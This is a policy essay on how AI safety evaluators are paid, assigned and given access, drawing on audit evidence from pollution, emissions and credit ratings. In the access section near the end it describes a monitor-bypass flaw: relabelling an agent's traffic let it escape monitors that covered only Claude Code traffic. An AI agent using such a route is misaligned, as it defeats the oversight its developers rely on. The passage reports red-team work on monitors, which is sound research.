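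Pressure can be stronger when the evaluators work inside the company. Boeing employed the people who certified most parts of its 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of these employees felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. METR's staff at Anthropic have more protection because they have a different employer, but they still depend on Anthropic for access.

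### When it pays to report a fault

Suppose that an evaluator finds a serious fault in a client's model. It may lose the client if it reports the fault, and it may get caught if it doesn't. Four numbers determine which choice costs it more:

- V is what the client is worth to the evaluator.
- q is the chance that a bad report loses the client.
- p is the chance that someone catches the evaluator if it conceals the fault.
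- L is what the evaluator loses if that happens.

Reporting costs the evaluator q × V on average, and concealment costs it p × L. The evaluator therefore gains by reporting when

p × L > q × V

If the client is worth $4 million to the evaluator and a bad report has a 30% chance of losing it, reporting honestly costs the evaluator $1.2 million on average. If an evaluator that hides bad results has a 10% chance of getting caught, its loss when caught, L, must exceed $12 million for honest reporting to be more profitable.

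Fines can't reach that figure for an evaluator with a budget of $1 million a year, which would go bankrupt long before it had paid $12 million. Raising a fine beyond what the evaluator can pay makes no difference. A legislator could instead raise p, for example by having someone else repeat part of the evaluator's work (a back-check), or lower q by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

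| Who chooses next year's evaluator | q | Average cost of reporting | L must exceed, if p = 0.1 | L must exceed, if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 0.30 | $1.2 million | $12 million | $4 million |
| A neutral body draws one of five, but the developer may veto one | 0.06 | $240,000 | $2.4 million | $800,000 |
| A neutral body draws one of five, with no veto | 0.01 | $40,000 | $400,000 | $133,000 |

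With a veto, I assume a bad report still provokes the developer 30% of the time, but the evaluator then loses only a one-in-five chance of getting the work, so q is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. Without a veto, q should be close to zero, and I set it at 1% in case the developer influences the neutral body. Losing $400,000 is a realistic threat even for a small evaluator.

Neutral assignment helps less if the developer has other ways to reward the evaluator. Consulting raised Enron's value to Andersen from $25 million to $52 million. With q at 0.3 and p at 0.1, that increase raises the necessary L from $75 million to $156 million. A neutral body for AI would therefore need to stop evaluators from selling other services to the developers they assess.

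The scandal destroyed Andersen, which lost far more than $156 million, so judging by the inequality alone, it should have reported the fraud. But Brundage and colleagues note that Andersen's internal incentives favoured keeping clients happy. The people handling Enron may therefore have had more to gain from silence than the firm did. This is a reason to ask how an evaluator pays and promotes the staff who deal with each developer.

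An unpaid evaluator can also have something to lose. METR needs access to new models for its research, and developers decide whether to give it. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid unwelcome findings. Refusing a developer's money therefore removes only part of what an evaluator could lose by displeasing that developer, though this does not show that METR has softened a report.

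### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. The regulator had sought out researchers in 2009 to help it reform its audits, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

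A 1996 court order required plants that could cause heavy pollution to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system already had several safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report.

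Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors often skipped measurements.

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Random assignment left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under new rules:

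1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

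Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

| Result | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings for particles in smoke that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| The same measure in the colleges' readings | 19% | 14% |

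Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it was randomly assigned, so better auditors joining the new scheme does not fully explain the difference.

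The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, which J-PAL describes as a 28% reduction in emissions. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those slightly over it had little reason to spend money on improvements.

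The researchers tested the new rules together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules also depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. In terms of the inequality, random assignment lowered q, back-checks raised p, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose.

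### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system had certification, rotation and the threat of removal, all of which people now propose for AI evaluators. False reporting was still widespread while the plants chose and paid their auditors. Legislators should therefore be wary of plans that accredit AI evaluators and rotate them every few years but let developers hire whichever they like. Rotation limits how long an evaluator can keep one client, but a lenient evaluator can still get work from other developers.

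The Gujarat scheme set a minimum price for its visits, and this would probably work for AI audits too. An evaluator that offers a basic AAL-1 audit for $50,000, when the estimate is $300,000 to $600,000, is probably planning to leave something out. A neutral body could set a minimum for each level of audit.

Accuracy bonuses would be harder to copy in AI audits. A pollution level has a true value, and two teams with the same instruments should get similar readings. Some facts in an AI audit can be checked in the same way, such as whether a developer ran all 50 of its promised hacking tasks before release. But no instrument can measure whether a safety framework is good enough. If a neutral body paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, the evaluators would have a reason to give the conventional answer, even when they had found something that others usually miss.

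Gujarat's experiment was also much larger, with 473 plants and, in its first year, 42 audit firms. Illinois might have ten developers and only a handful of suitable evaluators. If there were only four evaluators, a developer could stay on good terms with all of them, and each might reasonably hope to work for it one day. Random assignment would then leave q well above zero.

An audit firm could learn what it needed about a textile plant in a day, but an evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know the client is expensive. A three-year assignment might suit a frontier developer, provided the developer could not dismiss the evaluator early.

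Credit ratings offer useful evidence because few agencies issue them and a rating is a judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies appeared to have more business at stake. This suggests that payment can influence judgements as well as measurements, although the comparison was not an experiment.

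### A clearinghouse to assign evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would still pay for the audits through fees, but they could no longer choose a lenient auditor. Some of the fees would help new auditors enter the market.

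The weakest part is probably that joining is voluntary. A developer with something to hide could stay out, and one that disliked its first report could leave, which would bring back much of the original problem. Lawmakers could make membership compulsory for large developers, or at least require two years' notice before a developer leaves. Even a legal duty may not be enough without enforcement. About 30% of the plants in Gujarat filed no audit report in a given year, and the new rules did not significantly change that.

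The cost should be manageable. If the clearinghouse arranged ten audits a year at $1 million each and spent another $5 million on staff and back-checks, the total would be $1.5 million per developer. That is less than 0.5% of the $333 million a year that the smallest developer covered by the federal FRONTIER bill spends on AI. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The benefits of better AI audits are much harder to estimate, because they depend mostly on disasters that might never happen.

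The risk of mismatched assignments is a more serious objection. If only three of eight accredited evaluators can assess biological risks, a draw from all eight will send a biology job to one that can't do it more than 60% of the time. The clearinghouse could draw from the three specialists, but one might have recently employed someone from the developer, leaving only two. It could also appoint a general auditor at random and have that auditor bring in a specialist. This would be slower and more expensive, but neither the developer nor a single small evaluator would control the result.

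A developer may have a legitimate objection to an evaluator, such as a past leak or a tie to a rival. The clearinghouse could consider such objections if the developer published its reasons, with any secrets removed. That would be safer than an unrestricted veto, which a developer could use to block an evaluator for having found a fault.

Political control is harder to prevent. The Federation argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This is partly why it wants private auditors to do the technical work. But the clearinghouse would be federal, so an administration could try to send hostile auditors to companies it disliked and lenient ones to companies it favoured. A public draw under rules written into the statute would make this more difficult, but officials could still influence the outcome by deciding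 which auditors are accredited to enter the draw.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at July 2025 spending levels. The Frontier Model Forum could bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, which should also reduce the legal risk of competitors working together.

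They compare this to the origins of Germany's TÜV inspection companies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association is an encouraging precedent for paying jointly, but because it also insured the boilers, a careless inspection could cost it money. The proposed AI fund would not have to pay for a disaster that its assessors failed to prevent.

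If five companies paid an average of $30 million a year, the fund would have $150 million annually. Assuming each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including computing power, this would pay for 375 people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. The fund might therefore have trouble finding enough specialists, and should probably spend some of its early income on training.

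The proposed formula uses capital spending, which is a poor measure of a developer's size. A company that rents computing power may have very little capital spending compared with one that builds data centres to get the same computing power. A levy on all spending on AI development would be fairer. At a rate of 0.05%, the smallest developer covered by FRONTIER would pay about $167,000. That is not enough for even a basic audit, so the largest companies would subsidise the smaller ones. This seems reasonable, since the levy should not discourage new developers.

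A voluntary fund would also depend on its largest contributors. If one company provided $50 million of the $150 million and threatened to leave after a critical report, the fund would be in much the same position as Arthur Andersen. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Requiring each company to commit five years of contributions in advance would also prevent it, although the pressure would return as renewal approached.

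The fund could also limit innovation. Koivula and Tlaie want it to set eligibility rules, such as a record of finding faults in AI systems, and to keep a list of approved methods that it can update. A new evaluator whose method was not on the list would have no other large buyer. The fund could reserve perhaps 10% of its budget for evaluators and methods that do not yet meet the usual rules.

### Public money

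Taxpayers have an interest in safe AI, and they can pay for work that no company would buy. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) proposes federal support for independent audits and red-teaming through research grants, prizes, training, data and computing power. It also proposes that the government build its own capacity to evaluate AI, as a backstop in case private auditors do poor work. One reason was that many commenters on NTIA's plans worried that companies would capture the auditors they hire.

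Britain has gone furthest in this direction. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart, CAISI, has far less. A government institute does not need to win its next contract from a developer, so q × V is close to zero for fees. But if it depends on voluntary access to models, a developer can still make its work difficult.

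Governments also struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay. If their experts leave, the remaining officials may approve work they do not fully understand. Budgets depend on elections, so an institute could lose half its staff just as a dangerous model appeared.

A government can also favour some companies over others, or appear to. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy that Washington was keeping its AI rulebook private. If the government published its test procedures after use, and its reasons for choosing each company, outsiders could check whether it was treating companies alike. Governments could also give multi-year grants to several private evaluators, as long as the officials who deal with the developers did not choose who got the money.

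### Donations, free tokens and evaluators' own rules

Philanthropy pays for much of today's independent evaluation. A donor can fund an unconventional new method within weeks, without waiting for a legislature or a paying client. But Koivula and Tlaie consider such funding too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A donor might also own shares in a developer or have strong views about which risks matter, and an evaluator that relies on one large donor can be as dependent as one that relies on a single large client.

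Evaluators' funding policies differ a lot. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, and IT之家 reports that METR relies on individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI. But METR accepts free tokens from developers, and if a developer stopped providing them, it would have to buy them or do less testing.

Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to easily survive losing Anthropic as a client, but Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic names as leading the work, could come to depend on Anthropic much more. A rule on financial dependence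 should therefore cover the unit doing the evaluation as well as the parent company.

A legislator could make free tokens mandatory instead of banning them, since a ban would hurt small evaluators most. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the riskiest models are already expected to give external evaluators free access for testing (Fortune, 2026). A law could go further and set a minimum number of tokens for each kind of evaluation, which the developer must provide before testing starts and cannot take back. The evaluator would publish how many it received and what they would have cost. Any further tokens would come from the pool or the clearinghouse, so an evaluator that needed another $100,000 worth to confirm a fault would not have to ask the developer for them.

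## Using competition and demand to reward good evaluators

When a neutral body assigns evaluators, developers can't reward lenient ones by choosing them. Another approach lets developers keep choosing and relies on competition between evaluators to raise standards. It needs less official administration and leaves more room for new methods, but it works only if clients prefer careful evaluators to lenient ones.

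### The case for a market

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed what they call regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic. Their market would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which must show that their methods achieve the outcome.
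3. Every company in the field has to hire one of them, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The government keeps measuring the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how safe their clients are, because the licence sets that level. Clark and Hadfield hope the prospect of profit would draw engineers and investors into inventing better ways to check AI, which public budgets and salaries have not done. They imagine OpenAI's safety team leaving to become a start-up that sells its tools to the whole industry.

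The scheme depends on outcomes that are common enough to count. Within months, a government could compare the accident rates of cars overseen by two different regulators, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose two IVOs each oversee five developers for ten years. Each developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under the first IVO, and a 0.4% chance under the second. The first IVO has a 95% chance of a clean record and the second has an 82% chance, so the government would probably learn nothing about which was better.

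*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) partly avoids this problem by having experts judge the evaluators' methods. In its example, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group licenses companies whose tests justify high confidence that attackers could not use a model to help them make biological toxins. The group would start with this general principle and add specific requirements as it learned more. This is a sensible start, but convincing a panel is a weaker test than meeting a measured accident rate.

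The federal FRONTIER bill has a similar design, and its supporters make much the same argument. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the bill would create a free market of verifiers. King expects it to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government institutes. Each IVO would build a track record, and developers would avoid any with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, or any that charged more than its rivals. An IVO that did biased or shoddy work would also risk its licence.

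Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, argues that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. Fathom would rather have competing verifiers that can improve their methods and lose their licences if their work fails in practice. It takes no donations from companies, but it has a stake in the idea. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill that Fathom sponsored, reports that Fathom thought only a handful of organisations were qualified to be verifiers and counted itself among them.

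Developers have good reason to avoid evaluators that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer with a release planned for next week may also want to avoid evaluators that find too many faults. Of the incentives King describes, only the threat to the licence clearly encourages strictness.

### The case against it

Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock predicted the opposite effect from Anthropic's draft bill, with auditors competing to be cheap and undemanding. If the law requires an audit but nobody checks its quality, a developer gets the same legal benefit from a superficial audit as from a thorough one. Auditors who do more work than the law requires have to charge more, so they lose clients to those who don't.

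Bullock is not against competition in general. King quotes Bullock calling FRONTIER, under which IVOs also compete for clients, "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". FRONTIER differs from Anthropic's draft mainly in requiring IVOs to be licensed. Anthropic had been more open to licensing a few months earlier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a framework the company published in June that suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators.

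Even with licences, there may be too few clients for healthy competition. Hadfield and Clark warn that a market with only two or three AI companies could hardly support several regulators. If FRONTIER's adequacy assessments covered six developers and there were three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients on average and would lose half its licensed income if one left. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier to switch, but this would also make it easier for a developer to leave an evaluator for being too strict. Licensing the same IVOs in several countries would not help much, because the leading developers are mostly the same everywhere.

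Hadfield and Clark also expect competitors to watch one another and expose those that cheat. This may work for self-driving cars, because anyone can see a crash. But an AI evaluator's rivals usually can't see the confidential evidence behind its reports, so they could suspect that a report was too lenient without being able to prove it.

The people King hopes to attract may also have conflicts of interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes similar private governance bodies, notes that experts from the AI industry may still have money invested in it. Its possible remedies include making staff sell their shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the bodies' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would make it harder for former employees to favour their old employers,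 but they would not reduce an evaluator's incentive to keep its clients.

### Emissions tests in New York

Car emissions tests are a good source of evidence because the driver chooses the tester, pays for the test and wants a pass. New York State licenses private businesses to do the tests, and most of them also repair cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined years when the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages could not compete on price, leniency was a way to win customers, and a loyal customer's repairs were worth far more than the test.

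The researchers analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, the pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher, or about 0.09 points after adjusting for differences such as the car's age, model and mileage. Because only about 7% of cars failed, one more competitor meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

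Garages in busy areas might have been testing better cars, so Bennett and colleagues made further comparisons. Facilities that tested only their own vehicles, such as those belonging to police departments and electricity companies, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were competitors nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were much less likely to switch garages. It had more effect on older cars, for which the rules made cheating easier. The study was not an experiment, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than competition that fits all these results.

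Strict, honest garages lost business, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. New garages became more lenient under competition than established ones did, probably because they had few customers and could not attract more with lower prices. This is a reason to doubt that newcomers will raise standards in AI evaluation.

New York did supervise the market. In 2010 it made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The threat of losing a licence may well have reduced the cheating, but it did not remove the link between competition and leniency.

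AI evaluators can compete on price, so they have less need to compete on leniency. A minimum price for AI audits would stop evaluators from undercutting one another, but it could push them towards leniency if developers still chose the evaluator. The Gujarat pollution scheme avoided this by setting a fixed fee and assigning auditors at random.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the industry until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2008) used Fitch's growth to study how competition affected the other two agencies. As competition increased, the two agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which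 borrowers would default. The ratings also became less correlated with bond yields, which reflect investors' own view of the risk.

Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, had predicted something like this in a 2007 memo, suggesting that competition might penalise quality. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) quotes his remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since borrowers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades. Moody's would benefit from having fewer competitors, but investors' dislike of downgrades is not an obvious thing for a rating agency to admit.

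Later findings are less clear. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) finds no relation between Fitch's market share and corporate bond ratings after controlling for differences between industries that may affect both. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) examines ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. It finds that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after another competitor, DBRS, did.

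The evidence from credit ratings is therefore inconclusive. The emissions study is stronger evidence because it compared facilities that needed customers with facilities that did not. But a verdict on a developer's safety framework lacks the fairly clear right answer that an emissions test has, so leniency would be harder to detect and, probably for that reason, more tempting.

### Which rewards keep evaluators careful

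*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to show why a government reward for evaluators could fail if it were paid, on top of their fees, for each unsafe company they caught.

In the model, each private regulator chooses to be careful or careless. Being careful costs 1 unit more and gives the regulator a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company in the main example, while a careless regulator detects nothing. AI companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to be safe. Being unsafe lets them develop AI faster, so they are tempted to do it when their regulator is careless.

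Bova and colleagues compare two rewards, each worth 1.2 units. A "bounty" goes only to a regulator that catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. The table shows what each regulator earns when companies behave safely only if their regulator is careful.

| Reward | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
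|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1: its clients behave, so it has nobody to catch | 0: its clients misbehave, but it doesn't notice |
| Vigilant payment | 0.2: it keeps the 1.2 and has spent 1 | 0: the government takes the payment back |

Under the bounty, careful regulators lose money because they are good at deterring unsafe behaviour. In the simulations, they stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. With vigilant payments, many regulators stay careful where the risks are high enough to matter, although some still become complacent.

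The vigilant payment has limits too. If companies behave unsafely whatever the regulator does, a careful regulator must catch two competing companies, each with a 60% chance, so it has only a 36% chance of keeping its payment. It loses about 0.6 units on average and would do better to be careless. A payment above about 2.8 would keep it careful, but Bova and colleagues found that generous payments also lead regulators to slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

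The model's largest assumption is that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. If it found out only half the time, the payment would have to exceed 2 units instead of 1. The model is also purely theoretical, and its regulators and companies learn by copying their highest-earning peers. It is good evidence that a plausible reward can backfire, but legislators can't use it to decide how much to pay.

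A legislator could apply the idea by having the supervisor hold back part of the evaluator's fee for two years and return it unless someone finds a serious fault that the evaluator should have caught. Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million and a superficial one costs $300,000, so a careless evaluator saves $700,000. If the supervisor discovers 90% of missed faults, it needs to hold back about $780,000, but if it discovers only half, it needs to hold back $1.4 million, which is more than the careful audit costs. Small evaluators could not wait two years for that much money, so the supervisor would do better to improve its checks than to keep holding back more.

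Under FRONTIER, an IVO could lose its licence over an unsafe model, which is a harsher version of the same incentive. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's ability to test models, and an earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for it. That expertise could also help officials notice what an IVO had missed.

### Who gains from an accurate answer

Drivers in New York wanted their cars to pass inspection, and garages competed to pass them. A buyer who would lose money from a wrong answer should instead prefer a careful evaluator. Whether evaluators compete to be lenient or careful therefore depends largely on who is buying the evaluation and what they will use it for.

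A developer that privately hires red-teamers to find faults before criminals do wants accurate answers, so it has good reason to choose the best. It has less reason to want a strict evaluator when the results go to a regulator or the public, because a bad report can then delay a release. An evaluator's reputation for excellent private testing is therefore weak evidence that it will be strict in public.

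| Buyer or user | Why it wants an accurate answer | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To fix faults before release | A public failure costs it sales |
| Insurer | It pays for the accidents | The policy limits what it pays |
| Corporate purchaser | Faults disrupt its own business | Much of the harm may fall on strangers |
| Government purchaser | Faults disrupt public services, and it also answers to the public | Officials may only want a certificate for the file |
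| Prospective investor | To avoid overpaying for shares | It may plan to sell before a problem emerges |
| Court | To decide who should pay | It usually gets involved only after the harm |

**Insurers** have the most direct interest in accurate evaluations. AIUC-1, a standard from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sets out requirements for AI agents. Outside auditors check agents against it, and the company offers insurance for those that pass. Like Germany's early boiler associations, an insurer that accepts a lenient audit may have to pay for the resulting accident. This works only if the business that sets the standard bears a good share of the losses. If it earns commission on each policy while other insurers pay the claims, it has a reason to let too many agents pass.

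Insurance is much better suited to rewarding careful evaluation for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. If a policy pays up to $50 million and a careful evaluation cuts the yearly chance of a full payout from 4% to 2%, the insurer saves an average of $1 million a year, which is more than the extra $700,000 the evaluation costs. If the evaluation instead cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, the public gains $5 billion on average, but the insurer saves only $25,000 because its payout is still capped at $50 million, so it would choose a superficial evaluation. AIUC-1 may therefore greatly improve tests of customer service agents but do very little for tests of whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

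**Corporate purchasers** can make evaluation a condition of their contracts. Clark and Hadfield describe how clothing retailers did this in Bangladesh after the 2012 fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory and the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building. European retailers including H&M signed an accord on factory safety that outside arbitrators could enforce. Its board included trade unionists and a chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. A group of banks could similarly refuse to buy AI agents without a report from an evaluator the banks had chosen.

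The retailers acted only after disasters had drawn public attention to their supply chains, and AI purchasers may also wait for a disaster. A bank cares whether an agent leaks its customers' data, but has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model helps terrorists. Purchasers also have a reason to let others pay. A $500,000 evaluation makes no sense for one company that spends $200,000 a year on a model, but 50 such companies could share the cost for $10,000 each.

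**Governments** are in a better position to buy for the public as well as for themselves. A state could require an outside report for every AI system it buys above a certain price, choose the evaluator itself and let other purchasers use the results. It would need to require more than a pass, because an official who only has to obtain a certificate can choose the cheapest one. The version of SB 813 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2026 had an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. This would have let purchasers reward better developers, and given those developers a reason to hire an evaluator whose judgement purchasers trusted. The final law has no such standard.

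**Investors** are less reliable. Prospective investors want to know about a developer's hidden risks, but existing shareholders may lose money when an evaluator reveals them. The complaint in the Moody's memo about downgrades applies here too. Investors would be most useful before a large funding round, when they can insist on seeing an independent report and still decline to invest.

**Courts** have no stake in the outcome of a case, but the parties do. If a developer cites an audit in its defence, the injured person's lawyers will look for everything the auditor failed to check. An audit that withstands this scrutiny is more useful to the developer than one that doesn't. This rewards careful evaluators only if the court is free to decide how much weight to give an audit.

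### Legal protection as a reward

The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have had California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence against a claim, except for intentional misconduct. The aim was to encourage developers to seek certification without requiring it.

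The California Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that expert third-party checks were a good idea, but strongly criticised the reward. In one of its examples, a company buys a certified AI system for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one car kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The bill would also have given companies a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about them might make the harm seem intentional. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. Bullock later made the same argument about Anthropic's draft.

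The oversight was also weak. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier and could not have changed its plan. Certifiers would have audited their own independence. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce, even though many of its members might have gained from the protection. The Chamber objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying organisations.

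In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to weaken the defence. Certification would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overturn with evidence. Companies that used the system but hadn't developed it would have lost their protection. By July 2026 the committee's summary of the bill no longer included any such protection.

The final text in GovBuddy makes an audit relevant but not conclusive, which is close to what courts could already do. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that judges routinely consider whether a defendant followed industry standards and don't need a new defence to do so.

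A rough example shows how differently the first and last versions would reward an evaluator. Assume that a developer has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident with $200 million in damages, and that without an audit the victims would win 60% of the time. The developer's expected cost is $6 million. If a careful audit reduces the victims' chance of winning to 50% and a superficial one reduces it to 58%, the two rules compare as follows:

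| Legal rule | Value of a careful audit ($1 million) | Value of a superficial audit ($300,000) | What the developer would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | $6 million | $6 million | The superficial audit |
| Relevant evidence | $1 million | $200,000 | Possibly the careful one, but it only breaks even |

The complete defence gives developers a strong reason to obtain a certificate but no reason to seek a high-quality audit. The enacted rule rewards quality but gives developers little reason to pay for an audit, and they might also worry that an unfavourable report would help the other side in court. California's IVOs will therefore probably not get much work unless purchasers or insurers ask for audits or a later mandate requires them.

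A legislature that wanted to offer developers more could protect them only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Victims would still receive compensation for their losses. The protection should apply only if a neutral body chose the evaluator. Otherwise, developers would again look for the easiest audit that qualified.

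## Giving evaluators access and the right to publish

A skilled evaluator with no reason to be lenient can still miss a problem if it never sees the relevant part of the company. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let the agent bypass the monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and a tester with access only to the public model could have missed it however many questions they sent.

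### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors need "white-box" access to a model's inner workings, so that they can attack it more effectively or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. At the time, most auditors of leading models had "black-box" access, which let them only put questions to a model and read its answers. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to information such as code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

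| Access | What an evaluator can conclude | What it can still miss | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product treats ordinary users | Abilities that safeguards hide, and models used only inside the company | Very little |
| Versions without safeguards | What a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards | Whether the model is deliberately doing badly | Someone steals the login and misuses the model |
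| Model reasoning and internals | Whether the model hides abilities, and how its behaviour changed in training | How the company uses and monitors the model | Theft of the weights or training methods |
| Internal documents, systems and staff | Whether safeguards work and staff follow the policies | Anything that changes after the visit | Leaked trade secrets, and records that a court could demand |
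| Continuing presence | Whether fixes last, and what happens between releases | Whatever staff keep out of sight | Evaluators pick up secrets unrelated to their work |

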